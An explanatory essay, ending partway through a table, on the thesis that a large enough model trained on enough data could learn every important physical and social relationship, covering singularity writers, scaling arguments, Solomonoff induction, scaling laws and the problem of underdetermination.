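# Can everything important about the world be learned from data? A thesis attributed to singularity proponents, and the objections to it

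## The thesis, its versions and who holds it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves faster than people can follow. The usual argument for one comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far outdid the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The better machine could do the same, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known forecaster of the event, expects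 machines to match people at everything by 2029. He expects that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with them, as quoted in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to describe the singularity as present or very near. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk had been saying the same since January, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) collected these statements and added that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI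 'singularity'?* (2026) objected that AI systems cannot yet learn while in use or make themselves smarter.

That quarrel is mostly about self-improvement, but it revived an older one about knowledge. Critics say that believers in a singularity think a large enough model, trained on enough data about the world, could learn every important physical and social relationship. Nobody could test this thesis as stated, because it does not define how much is enough, and "learn" can mean anything from forecasting to explaining.

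### How a model learns from data

Picture a harbour where a gauge has recorded the height of the water every hour for twenty years. A model of that record is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, which engineers call parameters. For tides the natural formula is a sum of waves:

$$h(t) = h_0 + \sum_k A_k \cos(\omega_k t + \varphi_k)$$

Here $h(t)$ is the height at time $t$, $h_0$ is the average level, and each wave $k$ has a size $A_k$, a speed $\omega_k$ and a starting offset $\varphi_k$. Training begins with arbitrary values. The computer works out the heights that those values imply, compares them with the gauge, and measures the gap (the prediction error, for instance the average squared difference). Then it nudges every parameter in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. The fitted model will contain a strong wave that returns every 12.42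 hours and a weaker one that returns every 12.00. The first comes from the Moon and the second from the Sun, but the procedure works just as well for someone who has never heard of either. (Makers of real tide tables take the speeds from astronomy and fit only the sizes and offsets. A long enough record would reveal the speeds too.)

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, learns in the same way, with billions of parameters in place of a few dozen and with text in place of water heights. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its error is large when it gave a low probability to the word that in fact followed. Training searches for parameters $\theta$ that make this quantity small:

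$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The $w_i$ are the words of the training text (strictly, tokens, which are words or pieces of words), $N$ is their number, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns. Developers can train on a large part of everything people have written because the text already contains the right answers, so no person has to label it. They usually then train the model further on human ratings and on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Because current systems learn from more than recorded text, their successes may not show what can be learned from recorded text alone.

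Both error measures are averages over the training cases, so common cases count for more than rare ones. Great storm surges are rare in the harbour record, so a model can have a very low average error while getting them badly wrong. The distribution of the data is the set of probabilities with which different cases occur. Distribution shift is a change in this distribution between training and later use, for example because a dredger has deepened the channel. A low training error does not guarantee a low error after such a shift.

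The harbour record is also passive data, because the gauge recorded what happened and the learner caused none of it. An engineer who closes a sluice to see how the water responds instead gets data from an experiment she chose.

### Three versions of the thesis

The weak version of the thesis is only that the model predicts more data of the same kind. For the harbour, this means predicting next year's tide table, and harbour authorities have printed good tide tables for well over a century. Even the weak version is a large claim when extended to every physical and social record, but it is still only about forecasting.

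Now suppose that the town plans a wall across half the harbour mouth. The middle version is that the model also predicts what happens when conditions change or somebody acts. Every reading on the gauge comes from a harbour without a wall. The wall will change how much water gets in and when, so the fitted sizes and offsets will be wrong, though the speeds will stay right because the Moon and Sun set them. Nothing in the twenty years of readings indicates which parts of the model will still hold. Records from a thousand other harbours, some with walls, would help but would not be enough by themselves. Towns tend to build walls where the water is rough, so walled harbours will differ from open ones in other ways too.

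The strong version asks for explanations that reach kinds of case absent from the data. Here the model would have to get from harbour records to the theory of gravity, in which any two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ attract each other with a force

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. That formula covers comets, and it covers the tides on a planet with two moons, which no gauge has ever recorded. Newton, who found it, had the orbits of the planets to work from as well.

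Each version depends on a different kind of relationship. Suppose the harbour entrance is shallow, so ships come in at high water. The number of ships at the quay then predicts the height of the sea. This relationship is statistical, and it works for forecasting, but towing twenty ships in at low tide will not raise the water. The relationship between the wall and the water is causal, so the engineer can use it to predict what will happen if she sets a quantity herself. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ among the cases where $X$ happened to have the value $x$, while $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is its probability when somebody sets $X$ to $x$, which researchers call an intervention. Gravity is a law-like relationship. It holds across very different kinds of cases and determines what would have happened in cases that never arose, such as a Moon of twice the mass.

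The thesis covers both physical and social relationships. Social scientists disagree about whether societies obey any law-like relationships. If societies obey none, there are none for a model to miss, so defenders of the strong version have less to prove about societies than about tides.

### Who has stated it

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos comes closest to holding the thesis. His book *The Master Algorithm* (2015) describes five schools of machine learning, including one based on neural networks, and asks readers to imagine an algorithm that unites them. Fast Forward Labs (2015), a company that interviewed him about the book, quotes its central hypothesis that a "single, universal learning algorithm" can derive all knowledge, "past, present, and future", from data. This is the strong version of the thesis, because future knowledge includes theories nobody has thought of yet. In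 an interview with Inverse, Domingos gave a cure for cancer as an example, acknowledged that there are reasons for and against the idea, and said the only way to find out is to try.

His hypothesis differs from the thesis in a few ways, all of which make it easier to defend. In 2015 Domingos thought the right algorithm was still missing, whereas the thesis as critics put it assumes that the algorithm already exists and only needs to be scaled up. He also wrote that the algorithm will discover the knowledge if people give it "enough of the right kind of data", a line that strategy+business' *One Algorithm to Rule Them All* quotes from the book. If the right kind of data includes the results of experiments that nobody has run, somebody must still think of them and run them, and the hypothesis then implies little about what can be learned from the records that exist today. Domingos also told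 Inverse that people acquired their present knowledge "by experience and evolution". Both involve more than passive observation, because animals act and live or die by the result.

The hypothesis concerns what a learner can extract from data. It doesn't require a machine that redesigns itself at a growing pace, so a person could accept it without expecting an intelligence explosion. It does sound like a singularity theory in places. Domingos calls his algorithm "the last thing we'll ever have to invent", which is very nearly Good's phrase for the ultraintelligent machine.

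The other text critics cite is *The End of Theory* (Anderson 2008), by Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*. He starts with Google, which ranked web pages by counting the links between them, with no account of why one page is better than another, and translated between languages it did not, as he put it, "know". He then applies the same method to science. With enough data, he wrote, "the numbers speak for themselves", and researchers can stop looking for models. *The End of Theory* argues that science can do without theories, because "Correlation supersedes causation". It doesn't claim that data will yield theories, and it never mentions a singularity. Anderson thus defends the weak version of the thesis and thinks the other two unnecessary. In the harbour example, he would keep the tide table and drop the theory of gravity, although the table couldn't predict how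 a new wall would change the tides.

Anderson's best example shows the limits of correlation without theory. The geneticist Craig Venter sequenced DNA from seawater and found thousands of unknown species, each of which appeared as a stretch of sequence that matched nothing in the database. Anderson himself wrote that Venter could say almost nothing about what these organisms look like or how they live. Inferring a new species from an unmatched sequence also requires a good deal of biology about how genomes vary within and between species. Correlation was useful here, but it relied on a theory that others had already built.

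Scientists answered Anderson quickly. Three days after the essay appeared, Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a post on the blog of the university's centre for technology policy, called it a new low point for *Wired*. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *What Good is a Theory?* (2008), granted that giant datasets call for new strategies and gave an example from his own field. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would store about 15 petabytes a year while producing 10 petabytes every second, so a year of storage would hold a second and a half of output. A "trigger" selects within moments which collisions to keep. Physicists have to design it around some idea of which collisions matter, so they have already used theory to select the data before anyone looks for patterns in it.

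A third candidate is dataism, a word the columnist David Brooks introduced in 2013 for the growing faith in data. In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari used it for an ideology whose followers see the universe as a flow of data and judge everything by its contribution to processing that flow. Harari was describing this outlook, and he raised doubts about it himself. Dataism is a doctrine about what has value and who should decide, so someone could hold it without any opinion on whether a model could discover gravity.

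Little direct evidence links the thesis to singularity believers. In *The End of Theory?!* (2008), a short blog post about Anderson's essay, the writer wondered whether "everything is data", remarked that many people think so, and gave "singularity theory" as an example. The writer named no believer and cited no text, and was unsure whether data could describe somebody's soul.

### What singularity writers say about data

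Good expected his machine to be an artificial neural network with senses and limbs, which would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does, and not from records alone. He thought it would be easier to educate if it were something of a robot, because what a robot does is concrete. He thought it might even learn the meanings of words without its designers first solving the problem of meaning. But he named as a main difficulty how to estimate "the probabilities of events that have never occurred", a problem that would now be called distribution shift. He connected this with intelligence itself, which some people define as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture given at IBM six years earlier, Good (1959) had held that understanding depends on "both thought and experiment" and that a learning machine must have a built-in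 tendency to favour simple hypotheses, requirements that a learner with only data does not meet.

Vinge says very little about data. His forecast rests largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between computers and people, and biological improvement of the human brain. The last two start from minds that already understand much about the world, and Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building an artificial one. He does compare thought with simulation. People can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, and a machine could run them faster still. He does not explain how the machine would get a picture of the world accurate enough to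 simulate.

Kurzweil addresses the question most directly, and he treats data as a bottleneck. In *Future of Intelligence*, a lecture he gave at MIT about five years after joining Google, he told students that for deep neural networks "life begins at a billion examples" and that very often nobody has that many. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A million moves from human games made it only a fair player. It passed the best humans by playing against itself, which gave it as much data as it needed. This was possible because the rules of Go fit on one page. He said the same of mathematics, whose axioms take up a page or two. Driving is harder to simulate. Waymo's cars had to cover three and a half million real miles before the company had a simulator good enough for a billion simulated ones. Biology is harder still, because what a system learns from a simulator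 "will only be as good as the simulators".

Kurzweil complained in that lecture that language comes without annotations and that nobody would know how to annotate it. This complaint has dated, because next-word prediction uses each following word as the label. His remark about simulators has held up better. A simulator is a place to try out actions, so it seems to offer a way from the weak version to the middle one, but somebody has to build it from knowledge of how the real thing behaves.

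The thesis is a summary by critics. They combine Domingos's broad view of what can be learned from data with Anderson's confidence in the sheer quantity of data, and attribute the combination to singularity proponents, who were mostly arguing about something else.

### Which arguments for a singularity need it

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on the thesis. It requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and such a machine could be ignorant about ocean tides or the causes of inflation. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, define an intelligence explosion by what the resulting systems can do, with no condition on how they learned to do it. AI research also suits a machine unusually well, because many of its experiments run on a computer. A system that writes a program,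 runs it and reads the result is choosing its own experiments, so it does not depend on passive data. Vinge's routes through human brains depend on the thesis even less. Refuting the thesis would therefore do little to weaken the case for a singularity, and proving it would not show that an explosion is coming.

Two other claims often associated with the singularity do depend on the thesis. The first is that developers can reach superhuman intelligence by enlarging models trained on existing records, with no new kind of experience. The second is that such an intelligence would quickly work out the rest of physics, medicine and economics, largely by thinking about what people have already observed. Writers who take AI very seriously disagree about the second claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could learn a remarkable amount from a few frames of film of a falling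 apple, whereas Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects slow experiments and missing data to hold up even a very powerful AI.

Altman's forecasts fall somewhere in between. In June 2025 he expected 2026 to bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", as Fortune (2025) reported. This is part of the strong version, applied to some fields but not necessarily all. By August 2026 OpenAI was telling officials in Washington, according to Axios, that its model Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Those would be new results in the full sense. But they are in fields that Kurzweil had described as easy to supply with data, because a machine can generate its own examples and check its own proofs without observing anything. They are therefore weaker evidence about what machines can learn about harbours, cells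 or economies.

For those, the thesis needs an argument that predicting data well enough forces a model to represent whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made that argument about predicting the next word.

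## Why predicting data could teach a model about the world

Sutskever illustrates his argument with a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone in one room to reveal the murderer, and the next word to predict is the name. A reader who has picked up only the author's style can do little better than guess at random. Following the clues and alibis makes the prediction much more accurate. Sutskever gave this example to Jensen Huang in March 2023 and concluded that a network that predicts the next word more accurately also understands the text better.

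He put the claim more generally to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month. Predicting the next token well, he said, means you understand "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that the statistics of text result from people's thoughts, feelings and ways of acting, so a good account of the statistics has to include an account of the people. He also argued that a predictor of human text could outdo humans. If asked what a person of great insight would do, it might extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data to somebody who never existed, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". This last claim belongs to the strong version of the thesis, and Sutskever gave little support for it beyond his confidence that a good enough predictor could extrapolate in this way.

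Learning about the world from data is harder than the detective novel example suggests. Detective writers plant enough clues to identify the murderer, but nobody has made sure that the available data can settle what causes inflation. A model can also predict the murderer fairly well without following the plot, by relying on genre conventions, such as the first suspect rarely being guilty. So the argument needs a reason why such shortcuts should eventually stop improving predictions.

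### From prediction to compression

Sutskever moves freely between predicting text and compressing it, and the mathematics allows this. An efficient code gives short labels to likely words and long labels to unlikely ones. The best length for a word of probability $p$ is about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a word with a probability of one half takes one bit and a word with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Apart from the choice of unit, a language model's prediction error is therefore the number of bits per word that a computer would need to store the text with the model's help. (A fair count adds the length of the model itself, since otherwise the model could simply contain the text.)

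Twenty years of hourly readings from the harbour gauge make about 175,000 numbers. If we know only that the water can stand at any of 400 heights, to the nearest centimetre, each reading takes about 8.6 bits. If a tide formula predicts the height to within ten centimetres either way, only 21 heights remain possible, and each reading takes about 4.4 bits. The formula saves about 745,000 bits over the whole record, and its dozen waves, with three numbers each, take only about 1,200 bits to write down. The shortest description of the record therefore contains the tides, because the tides helped to produce the record.

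Most of the variation left after accounting for the tides comes from the weather. A fall of one millibar in air pressure raises the sea by about a centimetre, so shortening the description further requires including the weather. The central argument is that once a learner has used up the simple regularities, any further shortening has to come from features of the process that generated the data.

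For a single harbour, though, the shortest description of its tides is a list of waves that leaves out the Moon. Once the data include records from a thousand harbours, tables of the Moon's position and the dates of eclipses, it becomes shorter to state once how the Moon and the Sun move and pull, and then describe only the shape of each harbour, because the same cause helps explain many records. Defenders of the argument therefore care about the variety of the data as well as the amount. They are betting that a learner with enough different records will need less space to represent the common causes than to keep a separate list for every case.

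Text complicates this argument because people produce it. Suppose a harbour master rounds every tide height in his log to the nearest half metre. The best predictor of the log will round too. If he wrongly believes that the tide is always late on Sundays and records it that way, the best predictor of the log will also make the tide late on Sundays. A model trained to predict text therefore has to represent the writers first, including their mistakes, and the world only as far as it helps explain what they wrote. It often explains much of it, since people mostly write about things that happened.

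### The scaling hypothesis

The essayist Gwern Branwen worked out the argument for language in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he wrote in 2020 after OpenAI announced GPT-3. That model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input. Branwen follows an imaginary model through its training and gives rough figures for its error in bits per character. Before training, the error is 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies and spaces lowers it to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words (a "Jefferson" makes a "Washington" more likely) takes it below 3. At about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2 the model can sound human for a few sentences.

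From there, the model needs more skill for smaller gains. A model that understands which pronoun goes with "Janelle" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses between "he" and "she". Keeping track of whether someone in a story is alive or dead gains even less. People who guess the next character reach about 0.7 bits. Branwen, who writes that "the last bits are deepest", attributes the remaining gap of 0.4 bits or more to everything the model still lacks, such as common sense and an understanding of causes and other people's intentions.

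In a detective novel with ten equally likely suspects, a model that can identify the murderer saves 3.3 bits when predicting the name. A novel of 80,000 words has perhaps 480,000 characters, so at one bit per character, this shortens the encoded novel by less than a thousandth of one percent. The training procedure does reward understanding, but sometimes by very little, and it gives the same reward for a 3.3-bit improvement in predicting punctuation.

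Branwen argues that tricks such as memorisation become less useful as the data grow. Memorising sums is easier at first than learning to add, because a network can probably store tens of thousands of worked examples in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But it cannot store every sum on the internet. Memorising more sums takes more space, while the method of addition stays the same size, so at some point adding becomes the easier way to predict. Branwen generalises this in what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that, given an architecture developers can simply make larger, more sophisticated behaviour will appear as the easiest way to do well on all the data at once.

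His conclusion is about a model that predicts every string as well as a person could. He asks how anyone could deny that such a model understood. But developers measure average error, so a model could reach 0.7 bits by beating people at rare spellings, legal boilerplate and film titles while falling well short of them at reasoning. Only a case-by-case comparison would support his conclusion.

Branwen called the argument "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him, because it felt like a magic trick. He thought that finding the necessary signal might require more text than exists, that the models might need to be impossibly large, or that they might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without learning anything deeper. GPT-3 changed his mind, so for him the case rests at least as much on OpenAI's results as on the logic.

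### The Bitter Lesson

People who favour scaling also appeal to history, usually by citing *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards). Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a great deal of computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion Kasparov by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Some twenty years later, programs using search and self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical models outdid programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once used methods that looked for edges and cylinders, but have since replaced them with neural networks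 that have only a few built-in assumptions.

Sutton's essay supports one premise of the thesis, that designers need not supply the knowledge themselves, but it offers much less evidence about whether records can supply it. Sutton recommends two methods, search and learning, and the game programs among his examples generated their own experience. He wanted machines that discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered", whereas a model trained on the internet contains a great deal of what people have discovered.

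Sutton drew this consequence himself in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025. He said that language models scale with computation, up to the limits of the internet, but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. He also rejected Sutskever's central claim, arguing that a model of the world would predict what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. Patel objected that nobody could imitate trillions of words so well without building a model of the world. Sutton replied that imitating people who have such a model is different from having one.

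The compression argument gives Patel part of an answer, because when people write accurately about what happened, predicting their words is much the same as predicting the events. It doesn't help him when nobody has written about the matter, or when the outcome depends on what the machine does next.

### The ideal predictor

There is a precise version of the claim that a learner who looks for short descriptions will predict well. It begins with a definition of "short description" that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed. Fix a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it:

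$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \text{length}(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, while any program that prints the random number has to contain the number itself.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this into a method of prediction. Imagine feeding $U$ a program made of coin flips. A particular program of length $l$ comes up with probability $2^{-l}$, so each additional bit halves a program's chance. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

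$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The learner predicts the next bit of a sequence $x$ by comparing $M(x1)$ with $M(x0)$. Both sums exclude every program that contradicts the data so far and give the most weight to short programs. This formalizes Occam's razor and gives the learner a definite inductive bias (a preference among rules that fit the data equally well).

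Solomonoff later proved how well it works. Let a source produce a binary sequence, let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that bit $t$ is a 1 given everything before it, and let $\xi_t$ be the probability that his method assigns. Then the squared gaps between the two, averaged over what the source might produce and added up over the whole infinite sequence, have a finite total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

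Here $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* derives the result with a constant that depends on the choice of $U$ added to the right-hand side.

The proof uses the fact that the method is a mixture of all computable sources, in which the true source has a share of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The mixture therefore gives any sequence at least about that fraction of its true probability. This means that encoding a sequence with the mixture takes at most about $K(\mu)$ bits more than encoding it with the true source. A standard inequality turns this limit on extra bits into the limit on squared gaps.

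If a 1,000-bit program can describe the source, the total is at most $0.3466 \times 1{,}000$, or about 347. This limit holds over an infinite sequence, so the average gap must shrink towards zero. In expectation, the predictor can be off by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times, however long it runs.

The bound limits the distance between two probabilities but does not by itself limit the number of wrong guesses. If the source is a fair coin, even the best possible predictor is wrong half the time. Hutter therefore compared the errors of Solomonoff's method with those of a predictor that knows the source. If the source is deterministic, the informed predictor makes no errors and Solomonoff's method makes a finite number, fewer than about 693 for the 1,000-bit source (again up to the constant). If the informed predictor makes infinitely many errors, the number of extra errors made by Solomonoff's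 method grows only with the square root of the informed predictor's errors.

This is the best formal support for the thesis, and it suggests a meaning for "enough data". Each squared gap is at most 1, so a limit of 347 on the total doesn't constrain the first 347 predictions. If the shortest program for some part of society were a trillion bits long, the theorem wouldn't constrain the first 347 billion. It begins to constrain predictions when the amount of data exceeds the complexity of whatever produced it, and nobody knows that complexity for an economy or a cell.

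The result holds only under severe conditions. The source must be computable, since the mixture contains no others, though it may be random if a program can compute the probabilities. The predictor must calculate $M$ exactly, which no program can do, even with unlimited computation. The result also depends on the computer $U$. For any string, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore ask for a "natural" machine, but they admit that nobody has rigorously defined one.

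Defenders reply to the last two difficulties that predictors built on different machines converge as the data accumulate, and that computable approximations can replace the ideal. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies undermine each other, because the computable approximations do not always converge. Anyone who uses an approximation that a real computer could run may therefore lose the reason for thinking that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering.

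Even where all the conditions hold, the theorem applies only to the weak version of the thesis. It does not guarantee that the predictor will identify the true rule, because two programs that print the same sequence forever can both stay in the mixture without making the predictions worse. It also does not cover actions. The sum runs over the sequence that the source produces, and the predictor only watches, so nothing in the bound favours the programs that are right about the harbour wall.

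Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the ideal to an agent that acts. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. What it observes depends on what it does, so it isn't learning from passive data, and it gets no evidence about the results of actions it never tries. Nobody can run it either. Branwen lists AIXI among the algorithms that solve AI "in some theoretical sense", and he doubted pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict recorded text) because it might turn out to be another of them.

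### What the scaling laws measure

Real networks search for short descriptions only loosely, by nudging parameters, so whether they get anywhere near the ideal is a matter for experiment. Researchers train models of many sizes on different amounts of text and measure the error on text that the models have not seen. A formula of this kind fits the results well:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

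$L$ is the error, which researchers call the loss, $N$ is now the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited data, because a writer could have continued in more than one way. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters to hold all the regularities, and the third is the error added by training on too little text to find them. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast they fall as $N$ and $D$ grow.

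In an invented example, the floor is 1.7, the parameter term is 0.1 and the data term is 0.2, for a total of 2.0. If $b$ is one third, eight times as much text halves the data term, since the cube root of 8 is 2. That is half of everything more text could remove, but it lowers the total by only 5 percent, to 1.9.

This is why people can look at the same curve and disagree about whether scaling is efficient. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, start from the simpler law $L = A/N^{\alpha}$, without a floor, where $N$ can stand for data, parameters or computation. Published values of $\alpha$ lie between 0.05 and 0.10. At 0.1, halving the loss takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the resources, and at 0.05 it takes about a million times. The usual grid methods for solving equations in physics need only about 1.4 times the resources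 to halve their error. Random sampling needs four times, which numerical analysts already regard as poor. Succi and colleagues conclude that the "bigger is better" strategy uses energy unsustainably.

Critics had objected that the small exponents come from ignoring the floor. Once the floor is subtracted, the rest of the loss falls with an exponent of about one third, so halving it takes 8 times the resources rather than 1,024. Succi and colleagues accept that there may be a floor but say that it does not rescue the strategy, because as a model grows, the floor makes up a growing share of the total loss and the effective exponent of that total falls towards zero. A floor of 1 percent of the initial loss exceeds the rest once $N$ passes about a million.

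That is correct about the total, but it seems to answer the wrong question. If the floor is real unpredictability, no amount of money will remove it, and a slow fall in the total can mean that little remains to learn from this kind of text. In that case, the factor of 1,024 describes an improvement that is impossible. But researchers cannot observe the floor. They infer it from how the curve bends, and if they set it too high, they will mistake regularities the model hasn't learned for noise. Branwen would add that the deepest regularities barely show up in the curve.

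Succi and colleagues also repeat Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan's explanation of why the exponents are small. It treats the data as points in a space with $d$ independent directions. To halve the distance between neighbouring points, a learner needs $2^d$ times as many points. If the learner fills the gaps between points with straight pieces, the squared error falls with the fourth power of the distance, which gives an exponent of about $4/d$. Succi and colleagues estimate that $d$ is around 100 for language models, so the exponent is about 0.04. Rougher data make the exponent even smaller, and Succi and colleagues cite turbulent flow as a physical example of a signal that is far from smooth.

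In this picture the learner fills in between known cases rather than discovering a rule. Someone who discovers how to add no longer needs examples of every sum. The smooth loss curve doesn't settle whether networks often make such discoveries. One might expect frequent discoveries to make the loss drop in steps, but the loss averages over an enormous number of regularities, so thousands of sudden discoveries, each affecting a few words in a million, could also produce a smooth curve.

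A falling loss is good evidence that a model is getting better at predicting more text of the same kind, which is the weak version of the thesis applied to text. It doesn't show which regularities the model has found or whether they will still hold when conditions change. It is also a poor guide to what the model can do. Branwen used the scaling formula to estimate that a thousand times GPT-3's computation would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, but he said he did not know what such a model would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did.

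### Rising capabilities and where they came from

The obvious reply to Succi and colleagues is that capabilities have kept rising while the exponents stayed small. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a report on the search for alternatives, current models can carry out many long, complicated tasks without supervision, and there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The Olympiad gold medal that Patel cited to Sutton in 2025 and the research mathematics that OpenAI reported in 2026 are further evidence of rising capabilities. The critics Transformer quotes, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expect scaling to fall short of human-level AI, but this is compatible with scaling having worked so far.

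What developers were scaling matters to the thesis, though. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said it was ending. The supply of text for pretraining is finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Developers had moved on to scaling reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem, perhaps with thousands of intermediate steps, a grader scores the result, and the training procedure uses the score to make the steps of successful attempts more likely. Sutskever had heard from people on Twitter that companies now used more computation for this than for pretraining, but he did not estimate how much of the recent progress was due to it.

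He had not given up his argument about prediction, and still described the pretraining text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But a model's attempts in reinforcement learning are not passive data, because the model produces them itself. When Patel raised the Olympiad medal, Sutton answered that mathematical proof means working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned".

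## Why data never single out one rule

A finite record of the world always fits more than one rule. The tide formula $h(t)$ matches twenty years of hourly readings from the harbour gauge. With $t$ in hours and heights in metres, so does this one:

$$g(t) = h(t) + 3\sin(\pi t)$$

The added sine is zero at every whole hour, so $g$ agrees with $h$ on every reading that the gauge has taken or ever will take. They differ by three metres at half past each hour. A reading at half past ten would refute $g$ but not a formula that adds $3\sin(2\pi t)$ instead, because that term is zero at the half hours too. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where several incompatible rules fit all the available data.

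The readings fit $g$ and $h$ equally well, so they cannot be the reason everyone would use $h$ rather than $g$ to bring in a ship.

David Hume raised the general problem in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved ones will be similar. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because the idea that the tides will stop tomorrow contains no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because the fact that it has held so far is a reason to rely on it tomorrow only for someone who already accepts it. Hume thought that people expect the future to resemble the past out of habit, which in machine learning would be called an inductive bias, and that they could hardly do otherwise.

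### Grue

Even if we set Hume's doubt aside and accept that the future will resemble the past, we still don't know what to predict, because the future can resemble the past in incompatible ways. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed this out in the 1950s and invented the word "grue" to show it. The computer scientist Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses a version in which a thing is grue if it is green before January 1, 2030, and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. If emeralds are always green, they will be green in 2031, but if they are always grue, they will be blue.

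Goodman argued that we can't choose "green" over "grue" just because it seems simpler, since which word is simpler depends on the language. In English, the definition of "grue" needs a date. But for people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before 2030 and green afterwards), "green" would need the date, because they would have to define it as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards".

Aaronson thinks the choice of vocabulary matters less as theories get bigger. A speaker of the grue language can define "green" once and reuse it, so translation adds a fixed number of words however long the theory is. This is a good reply for physics as a whole, but Aaronson admits it does little for the emeralds, where a few extra words can change which rule is shorter. He adds that "green" seems to fit the structure of the world while "grue" does not, and that explaining why is a problem about the world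 more than about words.

### No free lunch

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved a set of theorems about this problem in the 1990s. A small example shows how they work. Suppose the harbour master wants to predict when the quay floods, and that flooding depends only on three yes-or-no conditions: whether there is a spring tide (an extra-high tide near new and full moon), whether the wind blows onshore, and whether the air pressure is low. These conditions have $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations. A rule predicts flood or no flood for each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. She has seen five of the eight combinations so far.

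| Spring tide | Onshore wind | Low pressure | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | not yet seen |
| yes | yes | no | not yet seen |
| yes | yes | yes | not yet seen |

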